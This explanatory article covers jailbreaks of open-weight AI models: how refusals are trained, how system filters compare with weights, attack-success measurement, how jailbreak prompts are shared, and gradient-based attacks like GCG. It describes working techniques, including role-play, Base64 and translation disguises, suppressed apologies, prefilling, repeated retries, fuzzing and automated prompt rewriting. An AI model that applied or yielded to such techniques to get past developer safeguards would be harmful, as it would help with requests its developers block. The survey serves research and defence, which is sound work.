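# Jailbreaks of open-weight AI models: how they are found and shared, and why guardrails differ

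## What are guardrails, jailbreaks and open-weight models?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a hosted model only through its developer's service, because the developer keeps the weights private. Both kinds usually come with guardrails, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as planning a fraud or building a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of running a model, that gets it to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The developer of a hosted model can watch for jailbreaks, repair the weakness behind them and ban the people who use them, but nobody can do this for a copy of an open-weight model on a stranger's computer. A common claim is that guardrails become weaker when models are open to inspection and jailbreaks are posted in public.

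Open-weight models are widely used. Seven of the ten models that handled the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight, according to a count by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Hall cited the count in September 2026 in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Hall considers the label imprecise because the developers usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

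### How a model comes to refuse

A language model takes text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model calculates these probabilities using numbers called weights. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights.

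Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts enormous amounts of text well. The pretrained model continues whatever text it receives and has little tendency to decline requests. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. Some examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, which shifts the weights so that, after a harmful request, tokens that begin a refusal become far more likely than tokens that begin an answer.

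A model that usually refuses a request may still answer it sometimes. For example, it may refuse in 95 runs out of 100 and answer in the other five, with the same weights and the same wording. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, encountered this when testing DeepSeek's V4-Pro model. The model occasionally refused hacking exercises, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a small number of times (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 2026).

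### Model-level and system-level safeguards

A model's refusal habit, the main example of a model-level safeguard, is part of its weights, so anyone who copies the weights copies the habit too. System-level safeguards, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans, operate outside the model. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), sorts defences by where they act. Some filter the input or output. Some add safety instructions to the system prompt, the text that a service's operator places before the user's. Others change how the model chooses tokens while it is answering, and others train the model further. Only further training changes the weights. The rest are programs or text that somebody has to supply each time the model runs.

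DeepSeek has measured how much a filter outside the model can reduce unsafe answers. On the company's own service, a program checks each user's question against a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and the answer to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with written safety standards, and the service withdraws the answer if that review finds a breach. For the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers added jailbreak templates from a collection of 2,232 to questions from their safety test, and gave the resulting prompts to R1 with and without this filter. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified 85.9% of the answers as unsafe without the filter and 4.3% with it. For the same questions without jailbreaks, the figures were 25.2% without the filter and 8.5% with it.

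The filter also had a drawback, because flat rejections of the ordinary test questions rose from 5.6% to 27.3%. DeepSeek tested its own filter with ready-made templates, so an attacker who adapted prompts to avoid the keyword list might well succeed more than 4.3% of the time. For someone who runs R1 at home, though, the relevant rate is the one measured without the filter.

A developer can publish the filter along with the weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such tools can be very valuable, but also call them trivial to disable for anyone who holds the model. The filter is a separate program, so the user can choose not to run it. A business that offers an open-weight model as a service can still add its own filters, as *DeepSeek-R1* advises. AISI points out that monitoring and bans require control over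 access to the model.

Developers also can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI can't recall and which had over three million downloads a month when they wrote. So the model's training to refuse harmful requests is the only guardrail that reaches every downloader by default, and a downloader can remove it by changing the weights.

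### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and tampering

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak in terms of a harmful request P that the model would normally refuse. An attacker rewrites P into a new prompt P′ and receives a response R. A judge, which may be a person or a program, then decides whether R fulfils P. The judge does not look at P′, because the rewriting may have disguised the request beyond recognition.

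As a harmless example, a publisher trains a model never to reveal who committed the murder in a detective novel. A reader asks outright and the model refuses, so he asks for a school quiz about the book with the answers filled in. The jailbreak has worked if the answers name the murderer, regardless of the quality of the quiz.

Prompt injection is a related attack that people often confuse with jailbreaking. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that somebody else wrote can act as a command. Suppose a web page about toasters contains a hidden line telling AI assistants to recommend one brand. A shopper's assistant reads the page and recommends that brand. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, calls this "indirect" prompt injection. The shopper is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the developer's restrictions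 are the target. NIST's "direct" kind, in which users try to override the operator's system prompt, overlaps with jailbreaking.

A third kind of attack changes the model itself. Someone with the weights can retrain or edit them until the model largely stops refusing, and can then share the altered model. Casper and colleagues treat this as tampering, a threat that open-weight models face in addition to jailbreaks. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the weights unchanged and has to work again each time someone uses it.

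### What the weights add

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to a model. Black-box access lets an attacker only send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access also lets them read the model's weights, gradients and internal activations (the table explains the last two). NIST's formal definition of white-box is stricter. It requires full knowledge of the system, including the training data, and NIST calls partial knowledge "gray-box". But NIST also describes open-weight models as offering ready white-box access, which is how the term is usually used.

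| | User of a hosted model | Holder of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Sees what the service lets through | Sees every answer in full |
| Token probabilities | Sees some or none, depending on the service | Sees the probability of every possible next token |
| Gradients (how much a small change in the input would change the output) | Cannot compute them directly | Can compute them |
| Activations (the intermediate numbers inside the model as it runs) | Cannot see them | Can read and change them |
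| System prompt | Usually cannot see or remove the operator's | Writes it, changes it or leaves it out |
| Start of the answer | Usually leaves it to the model; some services accept an opening | Can fix the first words and let the model continue, which is known as prefilling |
| Number of tries | Faces fees, rate limits and bans | Faces only the cost of computing |
| Whether anyone is watching | The developer can keep records and act on them | Nobody, on a private machine |

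The right-hand column describes someone who runs the model themselves. If someone uses an open-weight model through another company's website, most rows of the left-hand column apply instead.

Discussions of "open" AI sometimes treat a published architecture as if it gave the same access as published weights. The architecture is the model's design: how many layers it has, how wide they are, how they combine their numbers. It gives an attacker little by itself. Imagine a toy model that counts the punctuation in a question and computes

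score = a × (question marks) + b × (exclamation marks)

and refuses whenever the score is above zero. The formula is the architecture, and a and b are the weights. Someone who knows only the formula cannot tell whether an extra exclamation mark makes a refusal more or less likely. Someone who can also read that a = 2 and b = −3 sees that a question with one question mark scores 2, and that a single exclamation mark brings it down to −1 and gets an answer. In a model with billions of weights nobody can see this by eye, but an attacker can calculate gradients, which serve the same purpose.

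DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 from the same base model, and the two share an architecture. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, without the filter, V3 gave unsafe answers 36.4% of the time and R1 85.9%. Their design alone does not reveal this difference. It comes from their later training, and the results of that training are in the weights.

### Attack success rate

A jailbreak is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack, as scored by a stated judge. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate counts the attacker's goals rather than individual attempts, and an attacker may make many attempts at each goal. If a researcher tries 50 requests up to 100 times each, and 25 of them get at least one harmful answer, the rate is 50%, however many attempts failed.

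So every such figure should be reported with the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from choosing among 392 answers to each request, and the second from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

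If each try succeeds independently with probability p, all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 5%, an attacker who gets ten tries before the service bans the account has a 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, chance of success. An attacker who runs the same model at home, with an equally strong guardrail, and makes 100 tries has a 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, chance.

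The formula is right for a single request with a fixed p, but a test set contains easy and hard requests, and an average hides the difference between them. Suppose half the requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half never do. The average chance of at least one success is still 5% after one try, about 33% after ten, and 50% after 100. More tries won't raise it further, because half the requests never succeed.

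Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this in data from jailbreaks of leading models on 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of continued failure shrank exponentially with more tries, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across all requests approached 100% much more slowly, because a few requests had tiny chances of success. With Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, no requests were this hard. All of them eventually got through, and the average rose faster.

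Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, gives a rough check on the size of the effect. Chu and colleagues had reported that it answered 31% of their 160 test requests on the first try. If every request had a 31% chance of success on each try, fifty tries would almost always succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each request fifty times, with more random sampling and a slightly different judge, and got answers to 83%. Neither figure is a good measure of danger, because the 160 requests labelled harmful included one for tips on using dating apps.

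Tries may also not be independent. If the program always picks the most likely token, the same prompt produces the same answer every time, so 100 tries are no more likely to succeed than one. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the prompt can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

A jailbreak's measured success also depends on the judge, the tool that scores the model's answers. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages rare in training data. The attack scored 96.0% with a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a language model that also rated how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

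More tries make the problem worse, because a judge's false alarms accumulate along with the real successes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers. Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak, and in their baseline test none succeeded by any of their judges. They then drew 100 answers to each request, using the default sampling of a common program for running downloaded models. The success rate rose to 100% by the refusal-phrase judge and 50% by the stricter one, though some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

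## How are jailbreak prompts found and passed around?

People can find jailbreaks without a model's weights by typing a prompt, reading the answer, changing the wording and trying again. This works on both hosted and open-weight models. Most published methods don't need the weights either. Of the 34 attacks in Xu and colleagues' survey, 28 need only black-box access to the target.

### Why a change of wording can work

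Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced successful jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models to refuse. One is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions, as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Suppose the publisher's model from the previous section, which must not name the murderer in a detective novel, always opens its refusals with an apology. A reader could tell it not to apologise, which looks like a harmless instruction. If the model complies, its usual refusal becomes less likely, and once it has begun an answer, its pretraining makes it more likely to finish. Wei and colleagues tested a prompt based on this idea on GPT-4, then reversed the prompt's rules to encourage apologies. The reversed version got no harmful answer to any request in their dataset.

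The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model has abilities that safety training didn't cover. If the publisher wrote all its practice refusals in English, the model might refuse an English question but answer the same question in Welsh. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, which encodes ordinary text as a seemingly random string of letters and digits. Large models probably learn to read it in pretraining, but safety training probably includes nothing that unusual.

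The researchers tested attacks based on these weaknesses on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, all leading models in early 2023. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and another 317 that GPT-4 had written and that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when asked directly. The attacks succeeded on all 32 and on over 96% of the requests overall. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, however poor. The researchers had the impression that the answers were often informative, but their evidence for this is only anecdotal. They told both companies about the results and left their strongest prompts out of the paper.

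Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem. The conflict between objectives comes from the training itself, and a more capable model may have even more abilities that safety training doesn't cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter can't catch a request written in a code that only the model can read.

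Mismatched generalisation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent, but says researchers do not yet understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually, on the reasoning that safety training may cover each technique but not the combination.

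### The main families of prompt

Role-play prompts ask the model to play a character who follows different rules. For example, a reader might ask a publisher's model to play a librarian who has never kept a secret. The instruction to stay in character then competes with the model's training to refuse. These prompts are hard to filter out because many people ask chatbots to play characters for innocent reasons.

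Other prompts disguise the request. Some change its form by translating it, encoding it or splitting up revealing words. Others change its apparent purpose, as the school quiz in the previous section did. A disguise can fail if the model decodes the request without answering it, as often happened when Nguyen and colleagues used rare languages.

A third family of jailbreaks spreads the request over a conversation. A reader who wants the model to reveal the murderer in a mystery novel first asks who was staying at the country house, then who stood to inherit, then whose alibi failed. Each question is ordinary, but the answers together identify the murderer. Xu and colleagues describe these multi-round attacks as building up context until the model produces something it would have refused at the start.

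The literature review in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites research which found that adding emotional appeals, claims of authority or logical justifications to a jailbreak prompt substantially improves its chances of success. More capable models were sometimes more susceptible to this kind of persuasion than weaker ones.

### Who looks for jailbreaks

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in the two months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Some of the people worked for Microsoft or Google, and one handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. Others wanted to expose risks before companies built products on the technology, or hoped to get hired to do this work.

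Few of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worked systematically. Most non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, and most had no orderly record of what they had tried. One interviewee compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete", and others called it alchemy or spellcasting. Inie and colleagues listed 12 strategies and 35 techniques based on the interviews.

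The researchers describe the activity as non-malicious, but the way they found interviewees made this conclusion likely. They approached the people who were most active in public discussions and asked them to suggest others. The researchers acknowledge that someone who used jailbreaks to commit crimes would have been unlikely to say so.

Ordinary users also try jailbreaking. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a summer 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly. About a quarter said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, often out of curiosity, for fun or because they wanted the information. This broad definition of jailbreaking includes rephrasing an innocent question after an overcautious refusal.

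Writing a working jailbreak doesn't take much expertise. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study that asked 92 people from varied backgrounds to write jailbreaks. It reports that participants without any computing training succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking more highly tended to do better.

### The routes by which prompts spread

The first jailbreaks for ChatGPT circulated mostly as screenshots on Twitter and Reddit. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed also swapped ideas on Discord and Slack, and one mentioned TikTok. Professional testers had their own invitation-only Slack group. A few enthusiasts collected other people's examples in blog posts and code repositories, and the models' developers used these collections too. Only one interviewee recalled a complaint about publicising jailbreaks.

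Prompt-collection sites made jailbreaks easier to browse. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes one that ran from early 2023 to 2024. Anyone could upload a prompt, and the site published it after a brief check. Registered users voted it up if it worked and down if it didn't, and they could change their votes later. The site ranked prompts by net votes, so newcomers could start with the prompts that had worked for the most people.

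Researchers also spread jailbreaks. Xu and colleagues' survey covers 34 attacks, including DAN, a role-play prompt that began on Reddit, and 28 of them have public code. Other researchers collect prompts into datasets for testing models, like the templates DeepSeek used on R1. Inie and colleagues mention a worldwide contest in which players usually had to make a model print a fixed phrase saying it had been beaten. The organisers turned the entries into a large dataset of jailbreaks.

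### A picture of 2022 and 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study of how jailbreak prompts are shared. Its title comes from DAN, a character who supposedly "can do anything now". The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt websites and two existing datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, the first year of such sharing. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying largely on the labels that users had usually given them. To check the labels, three people independently classified a sample of 400 prompts, and they almost always agreed.

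At least 803 accounts posted a jailbreak, but 632 of them did so only once. Another 28 accounts continued posting them for more than 100 days and shared nine prompts each on average. The most active account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, moving on to newer models as they came out.

To see how prompts descended from one another, the researchers measured how many edits it would take to turn each prompt into each of the others. They then grouped similar prompts and found 131 groups, which they call communities. Each community is a set of prompts, though later summaries of the study can give the impression that it is a group of people.

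About 91% of the communities contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small communities had two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger ones had 24 accounts and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, and the rest soon disappear. Their tests on GPT-3.5 only weakly support this, since prompts from the large communities succeeded 68.5% of the time and a sample from the small ones 64.4%. A prompt's popularity must therefore depend on more than how often it works.

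New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites 23 days later on average. From September 2023 these websites were the main source, with over 75% of the jailbreaks in the following months. One group of related prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people sharing them asked each other not to post them publicly, where they might attract attention.

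The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 large communities. They combined each prompt with 390 questions in 13 categories that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and asked every question five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. They counted an attempt as a success if the model addressed the question rather than refusing or replying vaguely. The table gives the average success rates across the 13 categories.

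| Model | Access | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Hosted | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | Hosted | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | Hosted | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | Open-weight | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna | Open-weight | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly | Open-weight | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

The figures without a jailbreak look alarming partly because the prohibited categories included political lobbying and legal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the lobbying questions without a jailbreak. For questions about illegal activity, where refusals matter more, the rate rose from 5.3% without a jailbreak to 51.7% with the average one and 100% with the best. Five of the prompts had success rates above 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. But by November 2023,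 a new version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the prompts in the test.

On the one website that asked uploaders to name their target, about 90% of the jailbreaks were for GPT-3.5 and another 2.7% for GPT-4. Both models are hosted, so the public can't inspect them, and these jailbreaks did not arise from that kind of access. The prompts also worked on open-weight models.

### What these communities look like now

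No study since then has repeated the count on the same scale. *PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) used programs to monitor Reddit, the code-hosting site GitHub, Discord, X and security forums from January to May 2025. Removing near-duplicates left 198 prompts, of which 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from GitHub and 8% from the security forums. The programs did not monitor the kind of prompt website that had taken the lead in late 2023, so these figures can't show whether sharing has moved back from websites to chat servers.

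The researchers tested 71 altered versions of each prompt on nine hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content, ranging from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Models refused outright in 52.9% of attempts, and most of the remaining answers were ambiguous. Prompts that used psychological pressure worked better than those that used technical tricks.

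This 2.0% isn't directly comparable with the 68.5% from 2023, so the drop doesn't show that public jailbreaks have almost stopped working. The models are newer, but the measure also differs. Every altered version of a prompt counts as a separate attempt, and many alterations may ruin a prompt that used to work. An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, someone who tried all 71 versions of a prompt would have about a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^71). The attempts surely aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it could still be far above 2%.

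In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied criminal forums using more than 100 million posts and chat messages from over 15 years. They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption from it. Unskilled offenders got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts. The researchers think the role of jailbroken models in teaching hacking is overstated, because newcomers value the company of other hackers as much as the knowledge. They also found encouraging signs that guardrails were limiting new kinds of harm.

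Hand-written jailbreaks do not seem to have become more sophisticated over time, according to Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*. They drew on 2.2 million chatbot conversations, including some from events at two hacker conferences, and compared jailbreaks with ordinary chats on measures such as length, variety of words and readability. The differences were mostly negligible, and the complexity of users' messages stayed stable over time. The researchers suspect that there is a limit to what people invent by hand, and worry that academics could exceed it by publishing more sophisticated attacks for others to copy.

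But their method could easily miss clever jailbreaks. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if a program rated both the user's and the chatbot's messages as toxic, which would include an exchange of dirty jokes but exclude a polite, well-disguised request for something dangerous. Shen and colleagues instead studied prompts that people had labelled as jailbreaks, and found that these were about 1.5 times as long as regular prompts.

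### Shared prompts as raw material

A jailbreak prompt that has stopped working can become effective again when reworded. Shen and colleagues automatically reworded jailbreaks that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 mostly resisted. The most effective one's success rate had fallen to 47.7%. Translating it into Chinese and back raised the rate to 60.0%, and adding random typos raised it to as much as 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten rewrites to exceed a prompt's original success rate.

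Programs can do this kind of editing on a large scale. Software testers have long used fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks it. A jailbreak fuzzer starts with existing prompts, often from public collections, and produces variants. It keeps the ones that get answers and varies them again. It works without access to the model's weights because its only feedback is whether each variant succeeds. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a fuzzer that succeeded more than 90% of the time against models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when it started from weak prompts.

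Random changes to a prompt waste many tries. A language model can make better changes because it can read the target's refusal and rewrite the prompt to address it. Sakib, Kar and Das (2026), in *Adversarial Reframing*, mention an earlier method of this type that needed fewer than 20 queries. Using few queries matters most for hosted models, whose developers may notice and ban someone who sends thousands of suspicious prompts.

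Sakib and colleagues built their own system, THREAT, in which several language models work together. It starts with a request that the target refuses and rewrites it again and again. Each rewrite gets a safety score, which is higher the more harmless the prompt appears. If x is the current version and x′ a rewrite, the system looks for the x′ with the largest gain,

gain = safety score of x′ − safety score of x,

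provided that x′ stays within set limits of similarity to x. It stops when the score passes a threshold. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 1% of the finished prompts were flagged as harmful, while about 50% of the original requests met with a refusal.

A low rate of flags does not show that the prompts still obtained what the original requests asked for. Each rewrite can resemble the one before and appear safer, yet an answer to the last may not provide what the first asked for. The paper's own illustration starts with a request to use cultural studies to promote hate speech, which scores 0.05. After five rewrites, the prompt scores 0.80 and asks how people might misunderstand cultural studies, so as to guard against division. A model that answers this final prompt has arguably done nothing wrong.

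*Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) automates the writing of one kind of jailbreak prompt, which wraps a request in a story. For requests about hacking, these prompts worked on 67 of 72 with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and 64 with Meta's Llama 3, but only 18 with Google's hosted Gemini 2.5. The gap was much narrower for requests about violence, where they worked on 15, 14 and 11 of 27, respectively. With so few requests, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from about 25% to 59%, so the models may not have differed at all in this category.

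### Which features make a prompt work

Popular jailbreaks tend to be long and elaborate, and it is hard to tell by reading them which parts matter. To find out, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, assembled 100 templates (reusable prompts with a gap for the request), some from public sources and some of their own. They inserted each of 50 harmful requests into every template and sent the resulting 5,000 prompts to seven models from 2023 and 2024, for a total of 35,000 attempts.

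The researchers labelled the prompts for 37 features, such as length, tone and the number of steps in the task. They then trained a model to draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. Features with an arrow straight to harmful answers counted as direct causes. These included giving the prompted model an admirable character, asking for a task with more steps and supplying more background information.

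Arrows in such a graph are only inferences, and their number depends on the method used. The researchers' own method produced 213 arrows, while two standard algorithms produced 174 and 381 from the same data. The admirable character and the background information also appear among the direct causes of refusals, so they don't simply push a model towards answering.

A better test is to change a feature and see what happens. Pan and colleagues trained another model to rewrite prompts to strengthen the features they had identified. On their own data, the success rate rose from 23.7% to 28.0% for the Chinese model Qwen, and from 14.3% to 15.1% for Llama 3. Results varied more on public test sets. On one, the rate for Baichuan2, another Chinese model, rose from 11.0% to 26.8%, while the rate for Llama 3 stayed near 1%.

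The rewriting also made the prompts slightly longer. To check whether length alone could explain the gains, the researchers padded the original prompts with meaningless filler to about the same length. Qwen's rate rose by one percentage point at most, and Llama 3's fell slightly. Shen and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that although people kept making their jailbreaks longer, the correlation between length and success was weak (0.16) and could have been due to chance.

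## What do a model's gradients give an attacker?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute its gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input changes. In the punctuation-counting toy model from the first section, the output rises by 2 for each extra question mark and falls by 3 for each extra exclamation mark.

In a language model, unlike the toy model, the rates depend on the whole text, so a program has to recalculate them after every edit. It runs the text through the model, then works backwards through each calculation from the output to the input, which takes only a few times as long as an ordinary run. Developers use the same procedure in training to find out how to adjust the weights, while an attacker uses it to find out how to adjust the prompt. Users of a hosted model can't do this, because every step of the calculation needs the weights, which they don't have.

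### Turning a jailbreak into a search

Suppose a developer has trained a model never to say "banana". A user asks which yellow fruit people slip on in cartoons, and the model declines to answer. The user then adds 20 tokens of filler after the question and looks for the filler that makes the model most likely to reply "Sure, the fruit is a banana". In mathematical terms, the user is trying to minimise the loss

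L = −log p(target answer | request, added text),

where p is the probability that the model gives the target answer after that request and that added text. If p is 1%, L is about 4.6. If p rises to 50%, L falls to about 0.7, and it would reach zero if the model were certain to give the target answer.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to fill 20 places, so nobody can try them all. The user can instead improve the filler one token at a time, choosing from about 640,000 possible changes (20 places times 32,000 tokens). Someone with only black-box access would have to test these by querying the model. At one query a second, it would take more than a week to find just the best first change.

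A black-box attacker may also be unable to tell when a change helps. If a change raises the chance of "banana" from 1% to 2%, the model will almost certainly still refuse, and the refusal will look the same as before. Someone with the weights can read the probability directly and see that it doubled.

Gradients offer a shortcut. Inside the model, each token is a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient measures how L would respond to small changes in those numbers. For any replacement token,

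estimated change in L = gradient × (new token's numbers − old token's numbers),

added up over all the numbers in the list. One gradient computation therefore provides estimates for all 640,000 changes, and the user can rank them without testing any.

### Why the ranking is only approximate

The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current text, but replacing a token moves to a different point. In a simplified example, each token has one number, x, and the loss is L = 1 + (x − 3)². The filler currently contains "kettle", with x = 1, so L is 5 and the slope is −4. Two possible replacements are "spoon", with x = 2, and "Tuesday", with x = 7.

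| Replacement | Estimated change in L | Actual change in L |
|---|---|---|
| "spoon" | −4 × 1 = −4 | −3 |
| "Tuesday" | −4 × 6 = −24 | +12 |

"Tuesday" ranks first but makes the loss much worse. The estimate is reasonable for "spoon", which is close to "kettle", but useless for "Tuesday", which lies far past the point where the loss is lowest. The same thing happens with real tokens, so the attacker has to run the model on a sample of promising replacements and keep the one with the lowest true loss.

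In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the estimated ranking of the shortlisted replacements matched the true one. Agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.285 when they penalised replacements whose numbers were far from the current token's, which would count against "Tuesday" in the example.

*ADAPT* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task, which is to find prompts that strongly activate a chosen part of a model. Among shortlisted replacements, the ones that helped were spread almost evenly through the ranking. But when the researchers chose candidates without gradients, the top-ranked ones accounted for more than their share of the improvements. The ranking seems useful for choosing a shortlist, but not very useful for picking the best token from it.

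An attacker may not need the exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces it with a prediction that takes less compute. This can work because the attacker still uses the true loss to choose which change to the prompt to keep, so a poor prediction wastes some tests but can't force a bad choice.

### The method that made this practical

Gradient attacks were already routine against image-recognition programs, where an attacker can shift every pixel slightly. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, and early attempts to use gradients against chat models mostly failed. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the breakthrough with a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements at every position in the text added to the prompt,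 tests a random sample of them, keeps the best and repeats.

An attacker usually doesn't know the full answer to a harmful request in advance, and many different answers would do. Zou and colleagues therefore targeted only an opening in which the model agrees and restates the request, expecting it to continue from there. Targeting a single agreeable word would be riskier, because the search might find text that makes the model drop the request and tell a joke instead.

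The researchers attacked two open-weight models directly: Meta's Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chat model trained partly on ChatGPT's answers. They compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient method that considers replacements at only one position per step. In the hardest test, an attack succeeded only if the model printed an exact piece of harmful text. In the others, any reasonable attempt by the model to carry out a harmful request counted as a success.

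| Test | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Vicuna, GCG | Llama 2, AutoPrompt | Llama 2, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print an exact text | 25% | 88% | 3% | 57% |
| Answer a request, with text found for that request | 95% | 99% | 45% | 56% |
| Answer 25 requests, with one text found for all of them | 96% | 100% | 36% | 88% |
| Answer 100 new requests, with that same text | 98% | 98% | 35% | 84% |

Both methods nearly always worked on Vicuna for ordinary requests, so Llama 2 is the better test. The last row is the most worrying for Llama 2's developer because the attacker had to run the search only once, and could then attach the resulting text to requests that weren't used in the search. Some of these texts also worked on hosted models.

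On Llama 2, the shared text worked better than texts found for individual requests. This may be because a text that has to work for 25 requests can't rely on the peculiarities of one.

### Later gains in cost and success

According to Li and colleagues, the original GCG needed about 256,000 runs of the model for each harmful request, partly because its unreliable ranking of replacements made so many tests necessary. About 6% of those tests repeated texts the program had already tried. Their own version keeps a record of past attempts and favours the more promising replacements. It needs 32,000 runs and takes about a seventh of the time. In the current version of their paper, it succeeded on 78.1% of requests on average across five open-weight models, and on 88.7% with Qwen3.5-4B, a small Chinese model from early 2026.

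GCG can also get stuck, because it follows one path and may reach a point where no single replacement helps. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts many short searches and continues only the promising ones. It also gives more weight to the requests that the model still refuses, since an average can look good when only the easy requests are succeeding. These changes raised the success rates of several existing methods and saved time. AI systems can now do this kind of research too. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents recombined published gradient methods into new ones that got up to 80% of test requests past an open-weight safety filter, compared with less than 50% for the existing methods.

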